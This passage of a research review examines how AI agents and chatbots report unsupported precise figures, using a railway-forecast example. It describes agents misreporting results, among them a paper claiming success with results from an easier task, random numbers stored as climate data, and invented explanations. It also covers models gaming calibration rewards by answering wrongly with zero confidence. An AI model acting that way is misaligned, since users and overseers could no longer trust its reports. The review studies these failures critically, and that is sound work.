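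In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) re-analysed all 540 judgments and found that the judge had mostly objected to problems other than made-up results, even though failures like these have led some commentators to accuse agents of fabrication. The agent's paper didn't match its code in 52% of the checks for this, and reported numbers failed 38% of the checks of their source. Typically, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine. Only 1% of the checks for results typed directly into the code found any.

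The pass rate depends on the judge. In a sample of 30 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra passed 6. The researchers therefore also labeled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, 158 matched the right result in the agent's files, and the other 53 lacked proper support.

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. The researchers found no source for the other six. After they adjusted for how they had chosen the sample, misattributed numbers made up 81% of the unsupported ones.

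One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but its files gave that score for the baseline the method was meant to improve on. Another reported the result of one run as the average of three. A third reported a standard deviation as an error rate. A fourth reported a "multiplier" of 1.57, but the only match for that number was a log line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

An agent can also pass on the wrong result because it made the wrong request. Gurram tested this by secretly altering one detail of an agent's first request, such as by changing London to Manchester. When the altered request ran without an error message, 71% of the final answers were wrong, compared with 26% when the same models did the same tasks without interference. It was rare for an agent to notice the problem and repeat the request correctly.

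### Tracing a number to its source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that traces numbers without using a language model. It first collects numbers from the paper that have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent and at least two significant digits. It stores each number with the surrounding words or, if the number is in a table, with the row label, column heading and caption.

It then collects every number in the agent's result files, along with its label. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because an agent can write a number in any of these without running an experiment.

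Next, the program finds entries in the result files that round to the number in the paper. It ignores matches in bulk data, such as long lists of raw values, and scores the others by how many words they share with the paper. If C is the set of words around the number in the paper and E is the set of words in the entry's label and file name, the score is

(number of words in both C and E) / √(number of words in C or E × number of words in C)

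Suppose a railway report has nine relevant words around its 89%, the log entry has four, and they share three. Together they have ten different words, so the score is 3 / √(10 × 9), or about 0.32. If they shared only one word, the score would be about 0.10, which is below the program's threshold of 0.12.

Finally, the program repeats the process with up to ten false values close to the real one. For 0.4583, these range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If any of them scores as well as the real number, the match could easily be a coincidence, so the program doesn't certify it.

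In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. Its files contained the value 0.87487 with the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". This match scored 0.38, higher than any of the false values, and the program certified the number. Another agent reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in its files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11. The program didn't certify it, and the human annotators also concluded that it came from the wrong source.

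A simple search for the value would have accepted both numbers. Such a search accepted 87 to 95% of the unsupported numbers, depending on the sample, because a misattributed number is by definition in the files, and the files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. When the researchers searched for values they had deliberately made wrong, 88% of those values matched something.

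This makes the four-in-five figure less certain. If most wrong values match something in the files, many invented ones probably would too, and the annotators could have labeled them as misattributed. (The deliberately wrong values were close to reported ones, and the files may contain unusually many numbers in that range, so invented numbers could match less often.) The 1.57 that matched a timing line may be an invented number that matched by chance. A baseline's score reported as the new method's is less likely to be a coincidence. The study is good evidence that agents mix up real results, but it can't establish how rarely they invent numbers.

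The program certified 85 of the 211 labeled results, and 78 of those (92%) had the right source. Among the numbers it didn't certify, 57% in one sample and 72% in another also had the right source, so treating uncertified numbers as false would be wrong more often than right. The program makes mistakes on sentences that report several results at once and on tables full of similar values. An agent may also have calculated a number correctly but never saved it.

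Given the evidence the annotators saw, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 95% of the properly sourced numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. It works better combined with the program. Among the results the researchers hadn't used for tuning, the model and the program both accepted 52, and 51 of those had the right source.

### Simplified experiments

An agent can report a number from the right file but have run an easier experiment than the one it describes. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, audited 30 attempts by an AI agent to reproduce well-known machine learning papers and found faults in 17. The agent left 16 of the experiments incomplete and changed the procedure without permission in six.

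One experiment was supposed to test a training method called PPO on continuous control, such as moving a simulated robot's joints. None of the nine runs finished. The agent still reported success at continuous control, using results from the much simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart.

In another experiment, the agent couldn't download a trained text-summarising model called PEGASUS, so it trained one from scratch on 50,000 examples. This version did much worse than two models that the original PEGASUS had beaten. A reader who didn't know about the substitution might have concluded that the original paper was wrong.

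The audit's counts are rough. The software sorted faults into types partly by searching for phrases such as "random init", and two of the faults were results saved under unexpected names. The researchers blame many of the incomplete runs on limited computing power, so an agent with better hardware might have finished more of them.

A forecast could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the railway program keeps crashing when it includes the 20% chance of a new route. The language model could remove that part, get 63% instead of 52%, and still mention the route risk in its summary. Cutting the 10,000 draws to 500 without telling the user would also be misleading, but less harmful, because the standard error would rise only from half a percentage point to about two.

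### Remembered and random numbers among data

In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) describe 28 incidents from four AI systems they built for Earth science. In two of the systems, when a download failed, agents generated random numbers and stored them in variables named like climate model output. Any average calculated from those variables would have come from a real program run, so tracing it only as far as that run would not have revealed that the data were made up. The researchers' software now stops when it detects this pattern in an agent's code, which has already happened.

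In another incident, a system described an inland city as "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline". The data it had received didn't include this distance. The figure came from the language model's training and was roughly right, but a reader couldn't distinguish it from the figures that came from the data. "About 400 kilometres, from memory" would have been just as useful and wouldn't have implied that anyone had measured it.

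One system received an empty table after its climate data failed to load, but it still wrote a confident answer. Another reported more digits than its data could support, giving a drought frequency of 0.30 events a year to three decimal places. The figure came from only three climate models and was the same under two different emission scenarios, which the researchers took as a sign that it was noise.

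Ordinary software can also attach a real number to the wrong place. One system looked up western longitudes as negative numbers on a grid that ran from 0 to 360 degrees. For about fourteen months, it answered questions about anywhere in the Western Hemisphere with temperatures from the same latitude near the prime meridian. The system didn't crash, and the temperatures looked plausible. Kuznetsov and colleagues chose their incidents to illustrate different failures, and they warn against using them to infer how often such failures occur.

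Accurate numbers can also appear beside an invented explanation. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, describes a session in which Claude Fable 5 presented accurate tables from an experiment's files and, in the same confident tone, three unsupported claims about the study, such as what one of its programs was for. After Sánchez checked the documents, the model replied, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine." This is a single case, but it is a reason to check the railway's explanations separately, even if every figure in its tables came from the right run.

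### How far this applies to forecasts

None of these studies measured how often a forecast cites a simulation that never ran or reports a result from the wrong run. The rates could differ considerably from those in research papers. The 99 papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could check contained 14,577 numbers, or about 147 each, which gives an agent many chances to mix them up. A forecast with one simulation and three results gives it far fewer chances, though a forecast that compares a dozen scenarios would be closer to a research paper.

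Simulations that were never run may be a bigger problem in forecasts than in research papers. The research agents had to submit their working files with their papers, while a chatbot that answers the railway question may give only the answer. Nobody can trace the 63.3% to a run without the code and logs, which a forecaster could publish.

Tracing a number also proves less in a forecast. When an agent measures a program's error rate, the result file records something that happened, whereas the railway's log records only what a set of guesses implies. If the program had run and its log had clear labels, the checker could certify 63.3%. But nobody would have checked where the 14 months for land purchase came from, because the checker ignores whole numbers and the human annotators would have set that figure aside as a setting, not a result.

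## How precise figures affect people and other models

Few readers of the railway forecast will ask for a log, so most will judge the 63.3% partly by how it looks. Psychologists have tested how people react to precise figures and to ranges, usually in advice from another person or a simple statistical model.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments that Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published in 2014. In the first, volunteers saw other people's answers to geography questions, such as 21 miles or 20.85 miles, and judged that people who gave more digits had been more confident.

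The association's *New Research From Psychological Science* describes the second experiment, a game like the television show *The Price Is Right*. Volunteers estimated the prices of three objects with suggestions from an audience, then chose audience members to help them estimate more prices. They preferred people who had suggested prices like $63 to those who had suggested prices like $60.

Preferring precise figures is often sensible when they come from a person, because someone who says 20.85 miles has probably looked it up. But a language model can write 20.85 as easily as 21. If the people who rate chatbots' answers share this preference, it can also affect what models learn to write.

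Extra digits can also change how people use advice. *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Loschelder, 2020) tested whether 195 people would follow advice more as it became more precise, or whether very precise advice would backfire. The results supported the first prediction, though the relationship wasn't strong.

Janiszewski and Uy had found a similar effect in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment* (2008). In five studies, people adjusted a starting number to reach their own estimate, and they adjusted it less when it was precise. The suggested reason is that a precise number brings to mind a finer scale, on which the same number of mental steps covers less distance. A reader who thinks the railway forecast is too optimistic might therefore adjust less from 63.3% than from a rounded 60%.

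### Ranges make advice more persuasive

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that people were slightly more likely to follow a forecaster's advice when it included a range, even though a range admits some doubt. The finding comes from 12 experiments with 17,615 participants.

In most of the experiments, participants predicted a result, such as the total score of a football game, saw an adviser's best guess, and then chose which of the two predictions to submit for a cash bonus. Some saw only the best guess, such as 45 points, while others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. Adding the range made people about three percentage points more likely to choose the adviser's guess. The effect went in this direction in 11 of the 12 experiments and was statistically significant in seven.

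Adding a range can make even bad advice more persuasive. In one baseball experiment, the adviser's guesses were random and did worse than the participants' own, but adding a range still raised the share of choices in the adviser's favor from 31.1% to 35.4%.

The last experiment compared ranges of different widths. Its 1,959 participants guessed, for example, how many of 100 people preferred politics to sports. An adviser whose best guess was 56 gave either a 75% chance of 50 to 62 or a 95% chance of 46 to 66. Participants chose the adviser's guess 40.6% of the time with the narrower range, 40.8% with the wider one and 34.8% with none. A 95% range should be wider than a 75% range, so both advisers were expressing about the same amount of doubt. The experiment therefore didn't test whether an adviser gains by claiming more certainty, which is what a forecaster claims by giving an 80% range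 that is too narrow.

Another result suggests that narrow ranges could be more persuasive. In the 11 experiments where Gaertig and Simmons could check, seeing a range made participants significantly more likely to follow the advice in eight when their own guesses lay outside the range, but in only two when their guesses lay inside it. A guess that the railway will cost $5.8 billion lies outside the forecast's range of $4.59 to $5.41 billion, but inside the range of $4.05 to $5.95 billion that allows for correlated costs. The narrower range might therefore persuade a reader to give up that guess, even though it is reasonable.

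Readers reasonably value ranges, because a good range tells them more than a single number does. In earlier research by the same pair, which the Association for Psychological Science summarizes, people choosing between two advisers were more likely to pick the one who expressed uncertainty. The railway forecast benefits from that preference even though its range comes from guessed costs.

### When numbers and confidence don't help

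In the first experiment in Collins and Mandel's *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (2019), 258 people read about a financial adviser who thought a stock was "unlikely" to rise substantially or had "about a 20% chance" of doing so. Other versions used "likely" and "about a 70% chance". Participants then learned what the stock had done and rated the adviser's credibility.

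When a stock rose, advisers who had given it a 20% chance of rising were judged more credible than those who had called a rise "unlikely", but they were judged less credible when it fell. Collins and Mandel think this is because "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, while "a 20% chance" leaves the decision more open, so advisers who give a number get less blame for a bad forecast and less credit for a good one. Credibility did not differ significantly between advisers who said "likely" and those who said 70%.

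Readers of the railway forecast have to judge it now, years before the outcome. Collins and Mandel cite experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark in which the choice between words and numbers made no significant difference to credibility until people knew the outcome. So replacing "more likely than not" with "about 60%" might not make the forecast more credible, though neither group tested the effect of extra digits, as in 63.3%.

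Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. People who did badly tended to take high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence unless the situation seemed to justify it. Forecasters also appeared more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to another. A list of probabilities such as 90.6%, 63.3% and 9.4% might therefore make a forecaster seem more expert, whether or not anything supports the differences.

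*Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes Budescu and Wallsten's principle that an estimate should be only as precise as the outcome allows, and that someone who gives an exact prediction of something incalculable will lose credibility. But readers can apply this principle only if they can tell what is calculable. Someone who has never worked on a railway might reasonably assume that a computer can calculate an opening date.

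### Whether readers treat a chatbot as a speaker

Precise figures may influence people less when they come from a machine. *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) starts from the idea that people in conversation expect each other to give as much detail as is useful. If a friend reports a marathon winner's time to the hundredth of a second, most people infer that the race was close. A program that prints the same time doesn't intend to convey this, so people shouldn't draw the same conclusion from its extra digits.

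In an online experiment, 112 people estimated what a shop had paid for a DVD drive that it sold for either $30 or $29.75. When the price came from the shop, people put the shop's cost an average of $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. When a computer program appeared to calculate the price, they put the cost $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the precise one, and the difference was not significant.

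This is fairly weak evidence about machines. Each version had only about 28 participants, and the program's price was an average from three shops. An average often comes out at an odd number of cents, so $29.75 might have seemed uninformative even if a person had calculated it. People may also have thought that a shop charging exactly $29.75 had set its price close to its costs, an inference that wouldn't apply to forecasts.

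Ranges from machines can clearly persuade people. In ten of Gaertig and Simmons's 12 experiments, the advice was presented as coming from a statistical model. The increases were somewhat larger in the two experiments with a human adviser, at about four and six percentage points, but those two also differed in other ways.

A reader who sees 63.3% in a chatbot's answer may treat the chatbot as a speaker and assume it had a reason for not writing "about 60%", or treat it as a machine and assume a calculation produced the digits. Both assumptions can be wrong, and the second may be harder to give up when the answer mentions 10,000 simulated schedules. None of these experiments varied the digits in a chatbot's answer, so they can't show which assumption is more common or how much more weight it leads readers to give the figure.

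### Explanations and repeated answers

The reference to 10,000 schedules is also an explanation of where 63.3% came from. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether explanations help people spot a model's mistakes. In the study, 125 high school graduates judged answers from the model DeepSeek R1 to difficult exam questions in math, physics and chemistry. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

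The participants were in five groups of 25. People who saw only the answers accepted 60.4% of the right ones and 54.2% of the wrong ones. People who also saw an argument in favor of each answer accepted 74.0% of the right ones and 58.0% of the wrong ones. People who saw arguments both for and against each answer accepted 67.7% of the right ones and 46.9% of the wrong ones.

The paper's figures don't support its conclusion that reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, are "persuasive but not informative". People who saw the traces accepted 75.0% of the right answers and 54.0% of the wrong ones, so the traces helped them recognize right answers without making them accept more wrong ones. The evidence that one-sided arguments mislead people is also weak. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences of four or even seven percentage points could easily be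 due to chance.

In 83.0% of cases, people said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model had written that argument afterwards, to justify an answer it hadn't produced. A sentence about simulated schedules could give a reader the same feeling of understanding, even if no simulation ran.

A reader might instead ask the chatbot the same question several times. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, a single answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers, all to the same question. Everyone saw all three, in varying order. The questionnaires showed no significant effect on trust, which is unsurprising with so few participants, but some interviews suggest that agreement among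 the answers impressed people. One participant said of getting the same main answer every time, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought the model might be drawing on a reliable source.

One of the questions was a logic puzzle about which of three women has an elder brother. In one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira, who can't have one because she is the oldest child in her family. Two of those eight went on to reach the correct answer, Clarissa. Current models would find this puzzle easy, but ten matching railway forecasts could still rest on the same wrong guess about land purchase.

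### Models as readers

Other models may also read the railway forecast, for example when one AI agent passes it to another that must make a decision. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) tested how 12 models respond to panels of market data. The models had to predict whether a price would be higher at a later date, for example whether Bitcoin's price would be higher in 30 days. Such movements are nearly as hard to predict as a coin flip, and all the dates fell after the models' training data ended.

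A model could give a probability, search the web, or decline on the grounds that nobody could reliably predict the outcome. Aggarwal counts any probability as "commitment" and treats declining as correct.

In the main experiment, each model saw 24 cases with several versions of the panel. The full version had the current price, an earlier price, a label for the state of the market, and six trading indicators calculated from past prices and volumes. In a fabricated version, every number came from a different date for the same asset, and the numbers were consistent with one another. The models committed in 37.6% of cases with the real panel and 36.8% with the fabricated one.

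Aggarwal gives 24.5% as the rate with no panel, but those prompts still contained the price, its seven-day change and two indicators. In a separate set of 40 cases, models that saw only the question committed 6.5% of the time, compared with 54.0% for those that saw a full panel.

The match between real and fabricated panels is less surprising than it sounds. A panel from another date is an ordinary panel, and nothing in the prompt could reveal the switch. Even a skilled analyst would probably respond to the two kinds equally often on average. (When the panel visibly belonged to a different asset, the models committed only 3.5% of the time.)

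The effect of adding indicators is better evidence of a fault, since none of them made the price predictable. In a test with seven models, commitment rose from 0% with no indicators to 5.4% with two, 32.1% with four and 50.0% with seven.

The models differ greatly, which the averages don't show. The table gives commitment rates for the short panel, the full real panel, and a version in which only the six indicators came from another date.

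| Model | Short panel | Real panel | Indicators replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.2% | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 4–17% | 4–17% |
| Two OpenAI models and Gemma | 88–100% | 88–100% | 88–100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3.7-plus and two Grok models | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three Claude models account for about three-quarters of the rise from the short panel to the real one. They committed more often when only the indicators came from another date. When every number came from another date, their combined rate was 40.3%, the same as with the real panel. Qwen's zeros mean little because the software couldn't read three-quarters of its replies.

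The table is a poor guide to how a particular model will behave elsewhere, because a model's rate can change greatly from one experiment to another. Claude Opus 4.8 never committed with the short panel here, but it committed 86.1% of the time in a test on cryptocurrencies, sports and weather that used panels of about the same size. It must have committed on at least 58% of the cryptocurrency questions in that test, even if it committed on every sports and weather question. Aggarwal attributes the difference between the experiments to the choice of cases.

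Giving a probability isn't necessarily a mistake. A model that answers 52% has committed by Aggarwal's definition, but 52% is a reasonable forecast for something close to a coin flip. In the 40 cases, the full panel moved the average probability from 4.7 to only 7.7 percentage points away from 50%. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% had counted as commitments, the commitment rate with the full panel would have been 7.5% instead of 54.0%.

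The probabilities were still slightly less accurate than a constant forecast of 50%, with a Brier score of 0.281 compared with 0.250. When the models gave a 55 to 65% chance of a rise, the price rose only 35.3% of the time. Their forecasts tended to extend recent trends, which often reversed in this period. The forecasts also agreed about 90% of the time, so these are closer to 40 independent tests than to several hundred, and the models might have scored better in another period.

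The models could recognize the problem when asked. Instructing them to decide first whether anyone could know the answer lowered commitment with the full panel from 54.0% to 10.2%. An instruction of similar length to be thorough and diligent lowered it only to 47.6%.

The same instruction might help less with the railway, because its opening date is partly predictable and giving no forecast would waste what people know about similar projects. A second model would have to determine how far to rely on each input. If the first model passes on "land purchase: 14 months" without marking the number as a guess, the second has as little chance of detecting this as Aggarwal's models had of detecting a panel from the wrong date.

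## How training can reward unsupported precision

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it to write more of the answers that score well. The scores may come from people or models comparing answers, or from an answer key. If a forecast of 63.3% tends to score better than one of "about 60%", training will make such figures more common, even if nobody intended it. Precise figures could also come from the first stage of training, because the text used there includes many analysts' reports.

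### Learning from preferences

In preference training, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer collects many such choices and trains a reward model to predict them by giving each answer a score. If the first answer scores d points more than the second, the implied chance that a rater would prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), so a lead of two points implies an 88% chance. The developer then trains the language model to write answers that get high scores.

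A rater's choice records which answer they preferred, but not why. Suppose raters prefer well-researched forecasts, and those forecasts tend to contain decimals. A reward model that adds points for decimals will then predict the raters' choices fairly well, and the language model can get those points without doing any research. Training can also magnify a small preference. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites earlier work in which raters slightly favored longer answers and training greatly amplified that preference.

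Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor stated confidence. They took pairs of answers with a known preference and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each, choosing the number at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of an answer differed only in this number, the reward models consistently favored the copy with the higher one.

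Favoring high confidence is reasonable for the preferred answers, because a good answer deserves more confidence. But the reward models also favored it for the rejected answers. When the rejected answer had the high confidence number and the preferred answer had the low one, the reward models chose the rejected answer much more often than before.

The language models seem to pick up this bias. On common-sense questions, models mostly put their confidence near the top of a 0-to-10 scale after preference training, while their earlier versions used more of the scale. Leng and colleagues got better evidence of a cause by adjusting a reward model to favor high confidence on preferred answers and low confidence on rejected ones. Language models trained with it stated confidence levels closer to their actual accuracy and were about as accurate as before. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on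 grade-school math problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank by 6.44 percentage points.

Newer reward models have a similar fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the one at the top of a leading benchmark. They added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. All five models scored wrong answers higher without this hedge than with it. When the researchers hedged only the right answer, the models' accuracy at picking it over the wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

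The researchers largely corrected this by comparing a reward model's internal activity on hedged and blunt answers, finding the direction in which the two differed, and removing that direction. The reward models then scored blunt answers higher on questions they could judge correctly and hedged answers higher on questions they got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

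A similar correction for labels of low, medium and high confidence was less reliable. At full strength, it raised the correlation between the confidence a reward model favored and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that removing one bias can also shift training pressure to another, because reward models rely on several features that tend to occur together in good answers. If a developer subtracts points for decimals, a language model might regain those points with longer explanations or more citations. Earlier research found that reward models favor invented supporting details, and a sentence about 10,000 simulated schedules is such a detail if the model ran no simulation.

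### Judge models and elaborate answers

Developers often replace human raters with a judge, a language model that picks the better of two answers or grades each one. Researchers usually test judges by making a worse answer look better. In an example from *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), the right answer is a plain statement that nothing in particular happens to a phone left charging past 100%. The wrong answer cites a 2021 paper by "Sokolov et al." as evidence that such phones die.

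The closest test to the railway's 63.3% is one for "concreteness" in *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took pairs of answers that people had compared and used a language model to add specific details, such as numbers and technical terms, to the worse answer and remove such details from the better one. They then counted how many of a judge's correct choices became wrong.

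The share ranged from 7.8% to 38.2% across seven reward models. It was 68.6% for Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to judge, and 45.5% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but 5.6% for o4-mini and 1.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a similar test with added citations and appeals to authority, the reward models' shares ranged from 3.5% to 12.4%.

These figures may make the strongest judges look too good. The researchers kept a rewritten pair only if another strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still preferred the better answer, so they probably discarded some of the most misleading pairs. But some of the changed choices were noise. For one of the best reward models, 288 choices across all the biases tested went from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, a difference that could be due to chance.

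In this study, judges that reasoned before choosing tended to be less affected by the biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found the same for a different set of biases, including a preference for long answers.

In *BiasScope*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search for biases in other models. One bias they found in Qwen3-8B was "accuracy bias", a preference for answers that appear more precise or detailed even when the precision is wrong. When they rewrote wrong answers to appeal to this preference without changing the final result, Qwen3-8B's error rate as a judge rose from 36.7% to 46.4%.

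Rewriting the wrong answers to appeal to a supposed bias called "moral licensing" raised the error rate only to 37.1%, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the increase. But adding elaboration raised it to 46.8% and adding explanations raised it to 45.1%, so precision may have mattered only as one kind of detail. The judge was also a small model with its reasoning turned off.

Some LLM judges penalize embellishment. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six LLM judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade answers from 1 to 10. Almost all the embellished answers got lower average grades than the plain ones. Adding an inappropriate reference to an authority lowered GPT-4o's average grade from 9.12 to 3.94, while adding unnecessary words lowered it only to 8.78. The researchers report that they kept an embellished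 answer only if a judge based on GPT-4o had given it at least 9, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 3.94.

Judge models' preferences can also differ from people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models and judge models favored superficially altered answers at different rates than people did. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. People could open the answers' sources, but the four judge models could not. When the variety of an answer's sources rose by one standard deviation, people became 1.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, and the judge models became 5.2 to 7.5 points more likely.

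However, increasing the total number of citations by one standard deviation made people 3.5 points less likely to choose an answer, and made one judge 12.8 points less likely. A language model trained on these preferences would therefore learn to vary its sources rather than simply add citations.

None of these studies changed only the digits in a forecast, or only the description of how it was calculated. A direct test could write one railway forecast as "about 60%", 63% and 63.3%, each with and without the mention of 10,000 schedules, and compare the scores from several reward models. Until researchers run this test on many forecasts, the claim that preference training rewards unsupported decimals remains an inference from preferences for confidence and detail.

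### Right-or-wrong grading

Many questions have a known answer, so a program can grade responses to them without a rater. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that this kind of grading teaches models to guess. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

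"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence threshold t in the question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points (the paper mistakenly gives two), so a guess has a positive expected score only if its chance of being right is above 75%.

| Answer | Expected score, right-or-wrong grading | Expected score, three-point penalty |
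|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| Guess with a 30% chance of being right | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| Guess with a 90% chance of being right | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions an admission of ignorance could apparently still score lower than a fair answer with some invented details. Benchmarks test models rather than train them, but developers compete on benchmark scores, and many also train models on questions with right-or-wrong rewards.

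In one example of the habit this may encourage, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. "Sometime in autumn" would have been correct, but a grader looking for a date would give it no credit.

This helps explain why a model might name an exact opening date for the railway when it could reasonably give only a range of years. It explains extra digits less well, because right-or-wrong grading rewards only as much precision as the answer key requires. If the grader accepts any cost within 5% of the true one, "$5.03 billion" has no advantage over "$5 billion". If the question is whether the line will open within 48 months, the answer key contains only yes or no, so giving 63.3% doesn't raise the score either.

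OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can avoid hallucinating by declining to answer when uncertain. For most forecasts, a less specific answer would be more useful than none. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" don't cover every kind of answer, since a model can also express doubt by hedging or leaving out details. A grader would need some way to give partial credit for a range such as "four to seven years".

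### Imitating analysts' reports

A model might also write unsupported figures because it learned the form of a forecast from people who had data. GAO's published account of the Las Vegas medical center includes percentiles and a description of the method, but little of what the 14 experts said in their interviews. A model trained to predict documents like this could learn that percentiles usually follow a mention of simulated schedules, without learning to do the interviews first.

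The idea that training can reward unsupported precision is a hypothesis, with some indirect support from theoretical work by Kalai and colleagues. They show that a model fitted to text will tend to make errors even if the text contains none. Their argument starts with the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones in an even mixture of both. A model that can't do this well can't reliably produce only true statements. Its error rate when writing is at least twice its error rate on the simpler task, apart from small corrections.

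Birthdays are a good example because they follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will give wrong dates for at least about 20% of birthdays after pretraining. The wrong answers will still be plausible dates, because the model has learned the form a birthday takes. Similarly, the training text doesn't contain the cost of an unbuilt railway, but it contains many other railway costs, so the model can produce a plausible figure.

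The theory concerns false statements, though, and a probability like 63.3% isn't simply true or false. Human writing also contains plenty of rough guesses and admissions of ignorance, which a model could imitate just as easily. Comparing a model's forecasts before and after preference training would help separate the effects of imitation from those of preference training. If the earlier version already mentions simulations that never ran, imitation probably explains at least some of them.

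Leng and colleagues compared models before and after preference training. The earlier versions had already learned from example answers, but they stated a wider range of confidence levels than the later ones. Imitation alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the high confidence, though it might still explain the decimals and technical vocabulary.

### What the Brier score charges for a decimal

A developer can instead reward a model for giving accurate probabilities, for example with a low Brier score (the squared difference between the probability and the outcome). If a forecaster believes that the chance is q but reports r, the expected score is

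q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (r − q)² is zero only when r equals q. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the Winkler score for ranges.

The squaring is necessary. If the score were the absolute difference between the probability and the outcome, a forecaster who believed an event had a 65% chance would expect to lose 0.455 by reporting 65% and only 0.35 by reporting 100%. Training on that score would teach a model to report every moderate belief as a certainty.

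Under the Brier score, reporting 63.3% instead of a belief of 65% worsens the expected score by 0.017², or about 0.0003. This is a tiny increase over the 0.2275 expected for an honest report, and it would be very hard to detect. If a forecaster gave 63.3% for many unrelated events that each had a 65% chance, the expected difference in the average score would reach twice its standard error only after about 12,600 outcomes.

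The Brier score doesn't reward rounding either. If a model's estimate is exactly 63.3%, reporting 60% adds about 0.001 to the expected penalty under that estimate, which is a slight incentive to keep the decimal. For an event with a 65% chance, reporting 90.6% adds about 0.066, more than 200 times as much as reporting 63.3%. Training on the Brier score could therefore correct badly inflated probabilities while leaving the decimals in place.

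### Rewards for calibration

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still give useless answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions and state a confidence, c, that each answer was right. One reward was the Brier score with its sign reversed, which is −(1 − c)² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. A model can easily get the highest possible reward, zero, by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. With this reward, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B fell to almost zero. When rewards had this kind of loophole, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

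Adding one point for a right answer solves the problem. If the model has a chance p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p²

The expected reward increases with p, so the model gains by finding better answers. If the Brier score counts double, it becomes p − 2p(1 − p), or p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below one half. The model can then get a better reward on a hard question by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero.

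The table shows how accurately Qwen 2.5 3B answered questions about sets of sources it was given. The researchers had removed two sources from each set, so the model sometimes lacked information it needed.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
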